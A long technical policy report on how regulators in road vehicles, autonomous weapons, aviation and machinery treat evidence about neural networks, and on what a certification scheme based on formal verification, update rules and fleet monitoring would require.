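In June 2026 the UN forum adopted two texts on automated driving. The first is a regulation for countries that use type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it is number 185 and covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and quadricycles. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, and it also suits countries that use self-certification.

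The two texts have similar requirements. According to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. After release, they must monitor and report the system's performance, and each vehicle must carry a safety data recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

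Neither text sets a numerical pass mark for the whole system. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that there is no single performance metric.

An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows what a stricter rule looks like. It covers a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the automated car. If the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever

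time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the times are in seconds. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, which takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), or v/(2 × 6) seconds at the closing speed. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the system's reaction. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car must avoid every such collision if it has more than 2.02 seconds, or about 40 metres.

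That rule is close to the kind of specification verifiers need, and it has almost the same form as the barrier certificate for braking described earlier. Engineers would still have to prove that it holds for the closed loop, because it concerns a collision rather than a single braking command.

The new texts cover far more situations, and nobody could write a formula like this for all of them. A manufacturer can offer a proof as part of its safety case, but the authority has no agreed way to judge how much the proof should count. If the proof relies on generated images, the requirement that virtual test tools be credible is probably the best basis for questioning the image generator.

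Officials are still working out how to interpret the requirement that a system be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this safety level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One approach compares the system with a model of a reference driver in the same situation, and another judges the system's behaviour directly. With the first approach, a manufacturer could define the input set as every situation in which the reference driver avoids a crash. Two manufacturers with different reference drivers would then verify their systems over different sets of situations.

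A fuller guidance document was due for discussion in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, including by giving advice on evidence.

Regulation 185 should enter into force in early 2027, because the 1958 agreement normally gives member countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, which is too early for Regulation 185 under that procedure. The technical regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. China told the forum that its national rules would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions.

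The EU's type-approval law for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, sets performance requirements and tests. It also requires documents from the manufacturer showing that the system is free of unreasonable risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. According to the recitals, the law requires documents as well as tests because these systems are complex.

### Federal action in the United States

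The United States supported the UN texts, and its representative announced in January 2026 that the government would publish the draft technical regulation for public comment. A country that votes for such a regulation must begin its own adoption process but does not have to complete it.

Most of the recent federal actions remove obstacles to vehicles with unusual designs. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards that assume a human driver, in which case its manufacturer needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to adapt its standards on gear selection, windscreen clearing and lighting to vehicles without manual controls. These changes would make it easier to sell a driverless car but would not require tests of its driving.

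Two proposals would have gone further. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their safety processes to independent assessment. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026 would have required manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Neither would have required formal proofs.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a decision that is separate from type approval. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that nobody is controlling the vehicle or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

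The Act does not put a number on either risk. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, aimed at making vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As in the UN rules, a proof could support an application but would not guarantee approval.

The Act is stricter about what companies tell the government. Each authorised vehicle has a company answerable for how it drives, which commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it has a duty to provide. This rule might well cover a serious counterexample found before release. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

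### What the automotive standards ask of a network

Four technical standards shape the safety cases that authorities read. They are voluntary in principle, but a manufacturer would find it hard to justify ignoring them.

| Standard | Main concern | What it asks about a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | Requirements and checks in proportion to the risk, with no special rules for networks |
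| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards when nothing has broken | A search for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements, suitable data, verification, an assurance argument and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Safety of the whole autonomous product | A safety case that addresses training data, unfamiliar inputs and changes after release, with independent assessment |

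None of the four requires a formal proof about a network. ISO 26262 comes closest to recommending one. It grades risk from ASIL A to ASIL D (the most serious) and rates methods for checking small units of software at each grade. It recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D, and recommends neither for nor against it at A and B. At all four grades it recommends static analysis based on abstract interpretation, the theory behind interval and zonotope methods.

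These recommendations concern program code. An engineer could apply them to a neural network by proving that the code that multiplies its weights never reads outside its memory. That proof would be useful, but it would not rule out the network steering into oncoming traffic. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can list the ways a component might fail, and that end-to-end driving networks are among the systems for which this is hardest.

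ISO 21448 suits neural networks better than a standard that covers only faults, because a network can make a dangerous mistake even when its hardware and code have no fault. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. A verifier can help with the first task by proving that a fix works across a whole region of inputs, and with the second by finding a counterexample that nobody had thought of. It can do this only within situations that an engineer has already described.

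ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI but leaves developers to choose and justify their verification methods. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO issues before a full standard is ready. UL 4600 also lets developers choose their methods. It gives them long lists of topics to address but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

### How Waymo decides to release software

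No federal official approves a driverless car's software in advance, so the company's own procedure matters a great deal. Waymo has published more about its procedure than most operators. Its 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, sets "absence of unreasonable risk" as the overall goal and divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. A 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, turns this goal into criteria for reviewing each candidate release.

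The criteria include system safety, cybersecurity, predicted collision risk, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence includes engineering analysis and results from running the candidate software through many simulated journeys. Reviewers consider all the criteria together, so they cannot excuse poor behaviour near cyclists just because the average collision rate is good.

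One test compares the software with a reference driver, much as the British proposal would allow. Waymo's model represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict, a higher standard than an average driver. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and the Waymo system 75 per cent. The study covered few crashes, so the difference between the two figures is much less certain than it looks. It also tested only situations that another road user had started.

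Waymo's published criteria do not require a formal proof about any network. Waymo may use such proofs internally, but outsiders cannot tell. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence behind a particular release, because the papers describe the method but omit the full results. Waymo itself sets the thresholds for release and judges whether its software has met them.

### Autonomous weapons

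The US military has a formal approval process that involves senior officials at two stages. The main text is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover a network that steers an unarmed reconnaissance drone.

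#### Testing and approval

Both kinds of weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Developers must also show that any AI is as robust as its design requires.

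Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first stage and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. Before fielding, the officials must confirm, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions, that a legal review is complete and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

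Several categories are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attack. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in practice a human approves each attack. Two weapons with the same neural network could therefore face different levels of scrutiny.

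#### Where proofs would fit

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, but it sets no failure rate and does not mention formal methods. It makes one official responsible for overseeing new verification methods and minimum thresholds of reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that avoided mistakes by never firing would not meet the standard.

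For weapons, proof is more useful than an average failure rate because an enemy can choose the inputs. But the proof covers only a specified set of inputs, and the enemy can also use decoys and disguises that nobody included in it.

Proof may be best suited to the ordinary software around the network. The directive calls for engineers to identify new "operating states" after initial testing, and to consider further tests if the possible transitions between states change. Ghalan and colleagues note that model checking, an older formal method, is well established for control logic with a finite number of states. An engineer could use it to prove that a weapon never moves from searching to firing without passing through a state in which an operator has given permission. The proof would not show that the weapon had identified its target correctly.

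Developers also have to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If that means retraining a large neural network that processes camera images, proofs about the network become harder to maintain, because the weapon might go back into service before anyone has repeated them.

#### Changes in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security, and allows them to classify those methods.

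The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is much broader than local robustness, and no proof over a defined operating domain could establish it.

The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. NOTUS also says, fairly, that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, although the 2023 text does include general requirements to test it. Congress may add rules too. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved some, which is an early step towards a law.

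### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of product. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and must resist attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail.

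A local robustness proof is direct evidence that a network withstands some adversarial examples. But the Act does not define an appropriate level of robustness or specify how large an alteration (ε) the network must withstand, so a manufacturer could prove robustness for the ε it chose and still not convince an assessor.

Cars and aircraft are largely outside these duties. The Act lists their sector laws separately because those sectors already have their own authorities and approval procedures. Article 15 does not apply directly to products under those laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new sector rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness is part of that process. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

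The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies directly to machinery, and its rules for AI in such products start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, no machine has to meet Article 15 yet.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will affect machine builders sooner. From 20 January 2027, it requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example would be a learned system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. Manufacturers may dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. If it does not, some networks with safety functions could be exempt from this assessment.

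Engineers can apply formal methods to robots that work near people without proving anything about a neural network. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse, based on an industrial robotics competition, in which a runtime monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against a limit derived from standards for collaborative robots. The monitor enforces this precise requirement however the robot chooses its movements, provided the monitor can measure the distance reliably.

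### ISO/IEC 24029-2

One international standard does deal directly with formal methods for networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to use them to assess robustness. It is voluntary and applies to any industry. The assessor first defines a domain, meaning a bounded set of inputs, and then examines properties such as these:

- Stability: does the output stay the same, or within a set limit, across the domain?
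- Sensitivity: how much does the output change when the inputs change?
- Relevance: which inputs influence the decision, and are they the right ones?
- Reachability: can the network, acting in its environment, reach a given set of states?

The first two correspond to the local robustness and output bounds that current verifiers compute. Reachability covers the closed-loop analysis described earlier. Relevance depends more on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which parts of an image should matter. The standard also describes the main families of methods, including solvers and abstract interpretation, and explains where to use them, from design to monitoring in service.

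The standard gives manufacturers and assessors a shared vocabulary, which none of the approval rules provides. A manufacturer could cite it in a safety case for a car or in the technical file for a machine, but it does not specify how large the domain must be, which properties a pedestrian detector needs or how many unknown verdicts are acceptable. One manufacturer could follow it with a proof over the entire operating domain and another with proofs around 20 photographs, and the authority would still have to decide which of them had done enough.

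### Decisions and evidence by sector

| Sector | Who decides | Main evidence | Role of formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aviation authority | Development records, tests and analysis | Accepted for hand-written code, negotiable for networks |
| Road vehicles, UN type approval | National approval authority | Audited safety management, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Optional support for the safety case |
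| Road vehicles, United States | Manufacturer, with recalls by NHTSA | Declared compliance with equipment standards, plus the company's own safety case | None in federal standards |
| Road vehicles, Britain | Secretary of State for Transport, after type approval | Evidence that the vehicle drives autonomously, safely and legally | Optional |
| Autonomous weapons, United States | Three senior officials at each of two stages, with exemptions | Verification, realistic tests and legal review | Not mentioned in the 2023 directive |
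| Machinery, European Union | Manufacturer, with an independent body for some learned safety functions | Risk assessment and technical file, with AI Act duties to follow | Optional, with methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 |

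## What a certification scheme based on verification would require

In every sector described above, a manufacturer with a proof has to persuade someone to accept it as evidence. A certification scheme would set out in advance how much a proof counts. No authority runs such a scheme for neural networks, but the weaknesses described in earlier sections make its requirements fairly clear. The costs in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has published figures for a complete scheme.

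| Part | Who would supply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification with a named author | Standards body for shared properties, manufacturer for the rest | Expert time, mostly at the start |
| Rules for unknown verdicts | Authority | Political rather than financial |
| Access to the weights, or a substitute | Manufacturer and assessor | Security, or extra computing |
| Qualified verifier or proof checker | Tool developers | Development, then slower runs |
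| Exact identity of the approved system | Manufacturer | Small |
| Rules for updates | Authority writes them, manufacturer follows them | New test data for every release |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Manufacturer reports, authority acts | Staff and data storage for the product's whole life |

### An accountable author for the specification

A proof is only as good as the property it establishes, so someone has to be responsible for that property. In Levy and Perl's statistical procedure, a public authority sets the acceptable risk and engineers only measure against it. This division of work would suit proofs too. Levy and Perl expect the authority's decision to affect civil liability. A standards body could write the properties that all products of one type share, as the UN did with its formula for vehicles that cut in. The manufacturer would add properties that depend on its own design,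 and a named engineer would sign the whole list and state which hazard each property addresses.

Outsiders also need a way to object. They could present an obviously dangerous network that passes every property, or a recorded incident that no property covers, and either objection would be easy to judge. The author would have to amend the list or reply in writing by a deadline, and the authority would settle any dispute. Manufacturers should be able to object too, since a property can be too strict, as property 2 of ACAS Xu was.

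The authority can publish rules about distances and speeds. It should keep secret the reference images it uses to check local robustness, because developers could train on them.

### Rules for unknown verdicts

A limit such as "no more than 0.1 per cent of exposure may be unknown" is too loose for fatal hazards. American drivers in 2013 had about one death per 92 million miles. A vehicle that averages 25 miles per hour and makes ten decisions a second makes about 130 billion decisions over that distance. If any wrong decision could kill, and a backup brake fails once in 1,000 activations, then at most one decision in 130 million could fall in unknown regions if the vehicle is to match that rate. Showing that exposure is this low would take about 400 million independent observations by the 3/n rule.

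For the worst outcomes, the rule therefore has to concern the design of the vehicle. One possible version is:

| Worst result of a wrong output | When an unknown region is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | A separate safeguard, with its own proof, covers the region |
| Minor injury or damage | A safeguard covers it, or independent tests keep the failure rate below a published limit |
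| Nuisance, such as needless slowing | Its exposure is below a published share |

A percentage makes sense in the last row, because an authority might tolerate needless slowing for 0.1 per cent of the time, or 3.6 seconds an hour. The scheme should also fix the verifier's running time in advance, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by stopping it early.

### Access to the weights

A verifier needs the network's weights, which manufacturers regard as trade secrets. An assessor could run the verifier at the manufacturer's premises and take away only the verdicts, so Levy and Perl overstate the problem when they call it an insurmountable barrier for proprietary models. EASA suggests that authorities decide early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. That decision should cover access to the weights.

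Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) apply this to CROWN, the bound-propagation method described earlier. Their system, PANDA, can prove that a network is locally robust without revealing its weights, though like CROWN it is incomplete. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, it generates the proof in 5 minutes, and the assessor checks it in 10 seconds. The researchers report that PANDA handles networks four orders of magnitude larger than previous approaches could.

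PANDA protects only the manufacturer's secrets. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, a system that protects both sides. One party holds the weights, the other holds the input data, and a joint calculation reveals only the final result. The results match those of ordinary verification, and a run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds. An authority could use this system to keep its reference images secret from developers. But SecureCROWN's security guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and a manufacturer could cheat by entering the weights of a more robust network than the one it sells.

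A locked room is probably enough for a domestic manufacturer and a trusted laboratory. The cryptographic methods look more useful when the assessor works for a foreign government or also serves the manufacturer's competitors.

### A qualified verifier or a checked proof

The main contest verifiers are research programs that change every year, and qualifying each version for each manufacturer would be expensive. EASA's principle that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output offers a way to avoid this expense. The principle fits network verifiers well, although EASA did not write it with them in mind.

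An engineer can easily check a counterexample independently by running the input on the shipped computer. A verdict of "proved" would need a proof certificate and a separate checker to confirm it. Every manufacturer could use the same public checker, which would be qualified once, and could then choose any verifier, including one written by an AI system.

The word "fully" matters in the principle because existing certificates leave out the verifier's first simplifications and the chip's rounding. The checker should therefore start from the network and specification files that the authority holds, and the manufacturer has to deal with rounding separately. Running a second verifier is a weaker check because both programs may share a faulty file reader.

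Certificates would also make it easier for countries to recognise each other's approvals. A second authority could rerun a checker overnight, whereas reassessing a safety case takes experts and time. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without an agreed process, duplicated certification would probably make machine learning on aircraft too expensive to pursue.

### An exact identity for the approved system

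A proof applies to one set of weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants a static model under configuration control, with records that let engineers trace each version from the raw data to the delivered product. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, makes the identity exact, because changing even one digit of one weight produces a different hash. The authority's record should contain hashes or version numbers for:

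- the weights and the compiled program
- the software that scales and prepares the inputs
- the chip, its libraries and its number format
- the specification, the verdicts and the certificates

At start-up, the vehicle can compare its files with a signed copy of this record and disable the network if they differ. Manufacturers already check other software this way, so the check should cost little.

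A hash of the weights does not show that the compiled program uses them correctly. Either the assessor has to repeat the compilation and get an identical file, or the manufacturer has to verify the compiled version. If the weights are secret, the hash can be replaced with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. A commitment would also reduce the risk of cheating in a joint calculation, provided the protocol checks that the weights the manufacturer enters match the commitment.

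### Rules for updates

Proofs do not automatically carry over to a retrained network, so manufacturers who update often would have to repeat the whole verification for every release unless they can reuse some of the earlier work.

#### Incremental verification

Incremental verification reuses work from an earlier run. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that keeps the tree of on-off splits that branch and bound made for the old network. IVAN removes splits that helped little and starts the new run from the pruned tree instead of a single unsplit problem. It recomputes the bounds for the new weights in every remaining branch, so the old proof only guides the search and the new one is just as sound. In the best case, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

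*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Olive, a newer tool that searches the old tree starting with the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive finds violations much sooner than IVAN, but a proof has to cover every branch, so the two are about equally fast on true properties.

Three studies from 2026 report further gains, but two of them keep the network fixed and change only the query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records combinations of neuron states that cannot lead to a violation. These records remain valid when the next query concerns a smaller input set, such as when a manufacturer splits an unknown region or narrows the operating domain, but not after the network is retrained.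 *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that stores ranges of neuron values partway through the network for which the rest of the calculation has already been proved safe. A later query whose values at that point fall inside a stored range needs no further work, but if different queries leave different neurons unstable, few queries fit and the method can be slower than verifying each query separately.

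In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose solver the search tree from verifying one digit classifier as a starting point for verifying a different one.

| Study | What changed between runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ugare and colleagues, 2023 | Weights compressed | 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers, 3.8 times on ACAS Xu |
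| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Weights compressed or removed | 1.7 to 36 times as fast as a fresh start, depending on the network |
| Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026 | Input set made smaller | 1.35 and 1.92 times as fast on two tasks |
| Das and colleagues, 2026 | Altered pixels | 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method |
| Bosman and colleagues, 2026 | Different network | Average time down 64%, but 43 of 133 cases slower |

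Bosman and colleagues' average time fell from 978 seconds to 350, largely because 12 cases that had hit the one-hour limit now finished. They used a solver that is not competitive with the leading verifiers, so the gain may not carry over to them.

None of these studies tests retraining a network on new data, which a manufacturer would do every month. The closest evidence is a stress test in which Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was faster than verifying from scratch on all five networks, but with changes of 10 per cent it was slower on four of them. A manufacturer should therefore allow enough time to verify each retrained network from scratch, without relying on IVAN to shorten the work.

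#### Carrying a proof over with a margin

Engineers can sometimes keep the old proof and show that the new network's outputs barely differ from the old one's. *Revisiting Differential Verification* treats the case of a validated network that engineers prune, and perhaps retrain, before deployment. In the earlier steering example, the correction never exceeded 2 degrees and the limit was 2.5. If a verifier proves that the new network's correction differs from the old one's by at most 0.3 degrees anywhere in the input set, the new correction cannot exceed 2.3 degrees, and the property still holds.

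The comparison has to start from the last version with a full proof, because small changes can add up. Two monthly updates of 0.3 degrees each, for example, could raise the correction to 2.6 degrees. An update meant to change the network's behaviour in one region will fail the comparison there, so engineers have to verify that region again.

Small changes to a language model can add up quickly. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), two models received four updates in sequence, each with a declared subject, such as law. After ordinary updates, 19.0 per cent of one model's decisions outside the declared subjects had changed from the original, as had 41.1 per cent of the other's. Training designed to limit such changes reduced the figures to 4.3 and 5.8 per cent. Even then, a small average change can hide a large one in the situations that matter. One update trained this way changed only 5.3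 per cent of answers overall, but about 90 per cent of those most closely related to its subject.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents cryptographic proofs that let a developer show, without revealing a model's weights, that an update changed no more than a declared number of them, or that the change has a declared mathematical form. A third version, which limits the total size of the change, looks unreliable. With a limit of 1 and a 1 per cent error target, a normal approximation suggests that its test would catch an update a third over the limit only about one time in 20. Because changing a single weight can affect every output, these checks do not establish that the new model behaves well, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge.

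#### What a monthly update would demand

Suppose the invented delivery vehicle's braking network has 2,000 properties, and a verifier needs ten minutes for each. A manufacturer that retrains the network every month would have to:

1. freeze the new version and record its hashes
2. verify all 2,000 properties and check the certificates
3. test the compiled version on the vehicle's own computer, with new data
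4. update the exposure figures from the fleet's records
5. send the authority the record, with every changed verdict marked
6. release the update to a few vehicles first and keep the old version ready

Verification would take two weeks on one machine, or 33 hours on ten. A 2.4-times speed-up would cut the 33 hours to 14. The slow checker described earlier, at 106 seconds per certificate, would add about six hours on ten machines. For a network of this size, computing time is not the main obstacle to monthly updates, even without incremental methods, though it could be for a camera network.

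Test data are harder to get. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes releasing an update only if statistics show that it is not appreciably worse in any category, and otherwise keeping the old one. The first test of this rule used a small digit classifier and an update trained on only half the digits. All five candidates failed, as they should have. But each digit had only 35 to 37 test images and the tolerance was three percentage points, so it would have been hard for a good update to pass too. With 36 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 41 points at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 6,700 images per category, even if both versions score the same. A detector with ten kinds of object and five kinds of weather would need more than 330,000 labelled images a month. The images should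 be new each time, because developers learn from the old ones.

Collecting evidence on the road takes even longer. A thousand cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take slightly more than a month to cover the 19 million extra miles calculated earlier for a version that is 99 per cent certain to be no worse, and by then the next update would be due.

Updates would take the least work if the manufacturer changed only the parts that a fixed safeguard protects. If the emergency brake and its sensors stay the same, the manufacturer can retrain the main driving network every month without repeating the proof for the brake. The authority would need to confirm that the update has not changed anything the brake relies on.

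### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Some assumptions behind a proof can only be checked after release. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For a system approved partly on proofs, the most useful records are how often the inputs leave the specified set, how long the vehicle spends in unknown regions, and how often the safeguard takes over. If the manufacturer estimated fast driving on wet roads at 0.5 per cent of exposure and the fleet records 1.5 per cent, the release decision relied on an estimate that was a third of the recorded figure.

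The vehicle should also store the network's inputs and outputs from just before an incident. Bezzecchi and colleagues list accident investigation among EASA's reasons for requiring AI systems to record data. With the recorded input and the exact approved version of the network, an investigator can rerun the decision and see whether it broke a property, was not covered by the specification, or met a specification that was wrong, each of which requires a different repair.

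One confirmed counterexample affects the whole fleet, so the authority needs the power to restrict the operating domain within hours, for instance by banning a function at night, and to withdraw approval if the restriction is not enough. Restoring the previous version is quick, but it is safe only if that version does not have the same fault, so the manufacturer should first test it on every new counterexample.

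### Whether proof should be mandatory

A scheme like this could be voluntary, with proofs earning credit against other evidence, or the law could require them.

#### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for AI systems that are highly autonomous or used where safety is critical, because it cannot rule out failures in untested cases. They want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. This requires three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper sets out a research programme rather than a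 vehicle regulation, and much of it concerns systems far more general than a braking controller.

The barrier certificate for braking is a small example of the same idea, and its world model includes the assumed braking rate. It also illustrates the main objection, because a car on a wet road can brake more slowly than assumed, and the guarantee can then fail even though the proof is correct.

#### Weak models of the physical world

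Andrew Dickson (2024) develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about symbols, and their conclusions hold in the physical world only to the extent that the model describes it accurately. Dickson argues that for most of the threats people care about, the models are too approximate and the data needed to set them up are too hard to collect.

The objection is strong for systems that affect biology or society but weaker for a braking car, where only a few measurable quantities matter and engineers can allow for uncertainty. If they assume the braking rate of a wet road, the car brakes earlier than it usually needs to, but the guarantee covers both wet and dry roads. Engineers have long built bridges this way, using imperfect models and generous safety margins.

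Dickson's argument is strongest for perception. The image models from 2025 and 2026 described earlier partly address it, but nobody has shown that any of them covers what a real camera records in real weather. A probability of harm calculated from the model also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which the proof cannot supply. If a law required a quantitative guarantee for a whole camera-driven car, then for now either nobody would apply or applicants would submit numbers that nobody should believe.

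#### The cost of delay

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the release of automated cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver and compared it with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they examined, and in many of them the long-run difference exceeded half a million American lives. Early release puts more safe cars on the road sooner, and the cars improve with experience.

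Their model assumes that the cars are 10 per cent safer, which is hard to establish before release. By the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock, detecting a 10 per cent improvement in the death rate would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving. The improvement with experience also depends on updates making the cars safer, which the update rules are supposed to ensure. So the argument is a good reason not to demand near-perfection, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence that the car is better than a human driver.

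Waymo's record is a stronger argument against a blanket requirement, because the company's published release criteria include no proof about any network. No current verifier could have proved a full set of safety properties for such networks. A law requiring those proofs would have kept the cars off the road, and on Waymo's figures, most of the 55 serious crashes the cars avoided would have happened. But Waymo is one careful company with a great deal of other evidence, so we can infer little from its record about what a less careful company would do under the same rules.

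#### Proof for small, critical components

The middle position, close to what Zheng and colleagues recommend, is to require proof only where it is feasible and the stakes are high. This fits EASA's view that the assurance effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the AI system. Candidates include collision-avoidance networks, emergency-braking logic and the monitors that switch to a safe controller. They mostly work with distances and speeds, and verifiers can already handle networks of their size.

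If the law required proof for small networks but exempted large ones, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by merging its small braking network into a large end-to-end network, which would make the car harder to assess. The law should therefore attach the requirement to the function, so that any car that brakes automatically for a stopped vehicle would need a proved braking safeguard, whatever kind of network does the ordinary driving.

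The requirement would still not cover every serious hazard. A safeguard can brake for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars only if a sensor detects her first, and no current proof guarantees that detection in real traffic. For detection, the authority would have to rely on statistical evidence and on sensors that fail in different ways.
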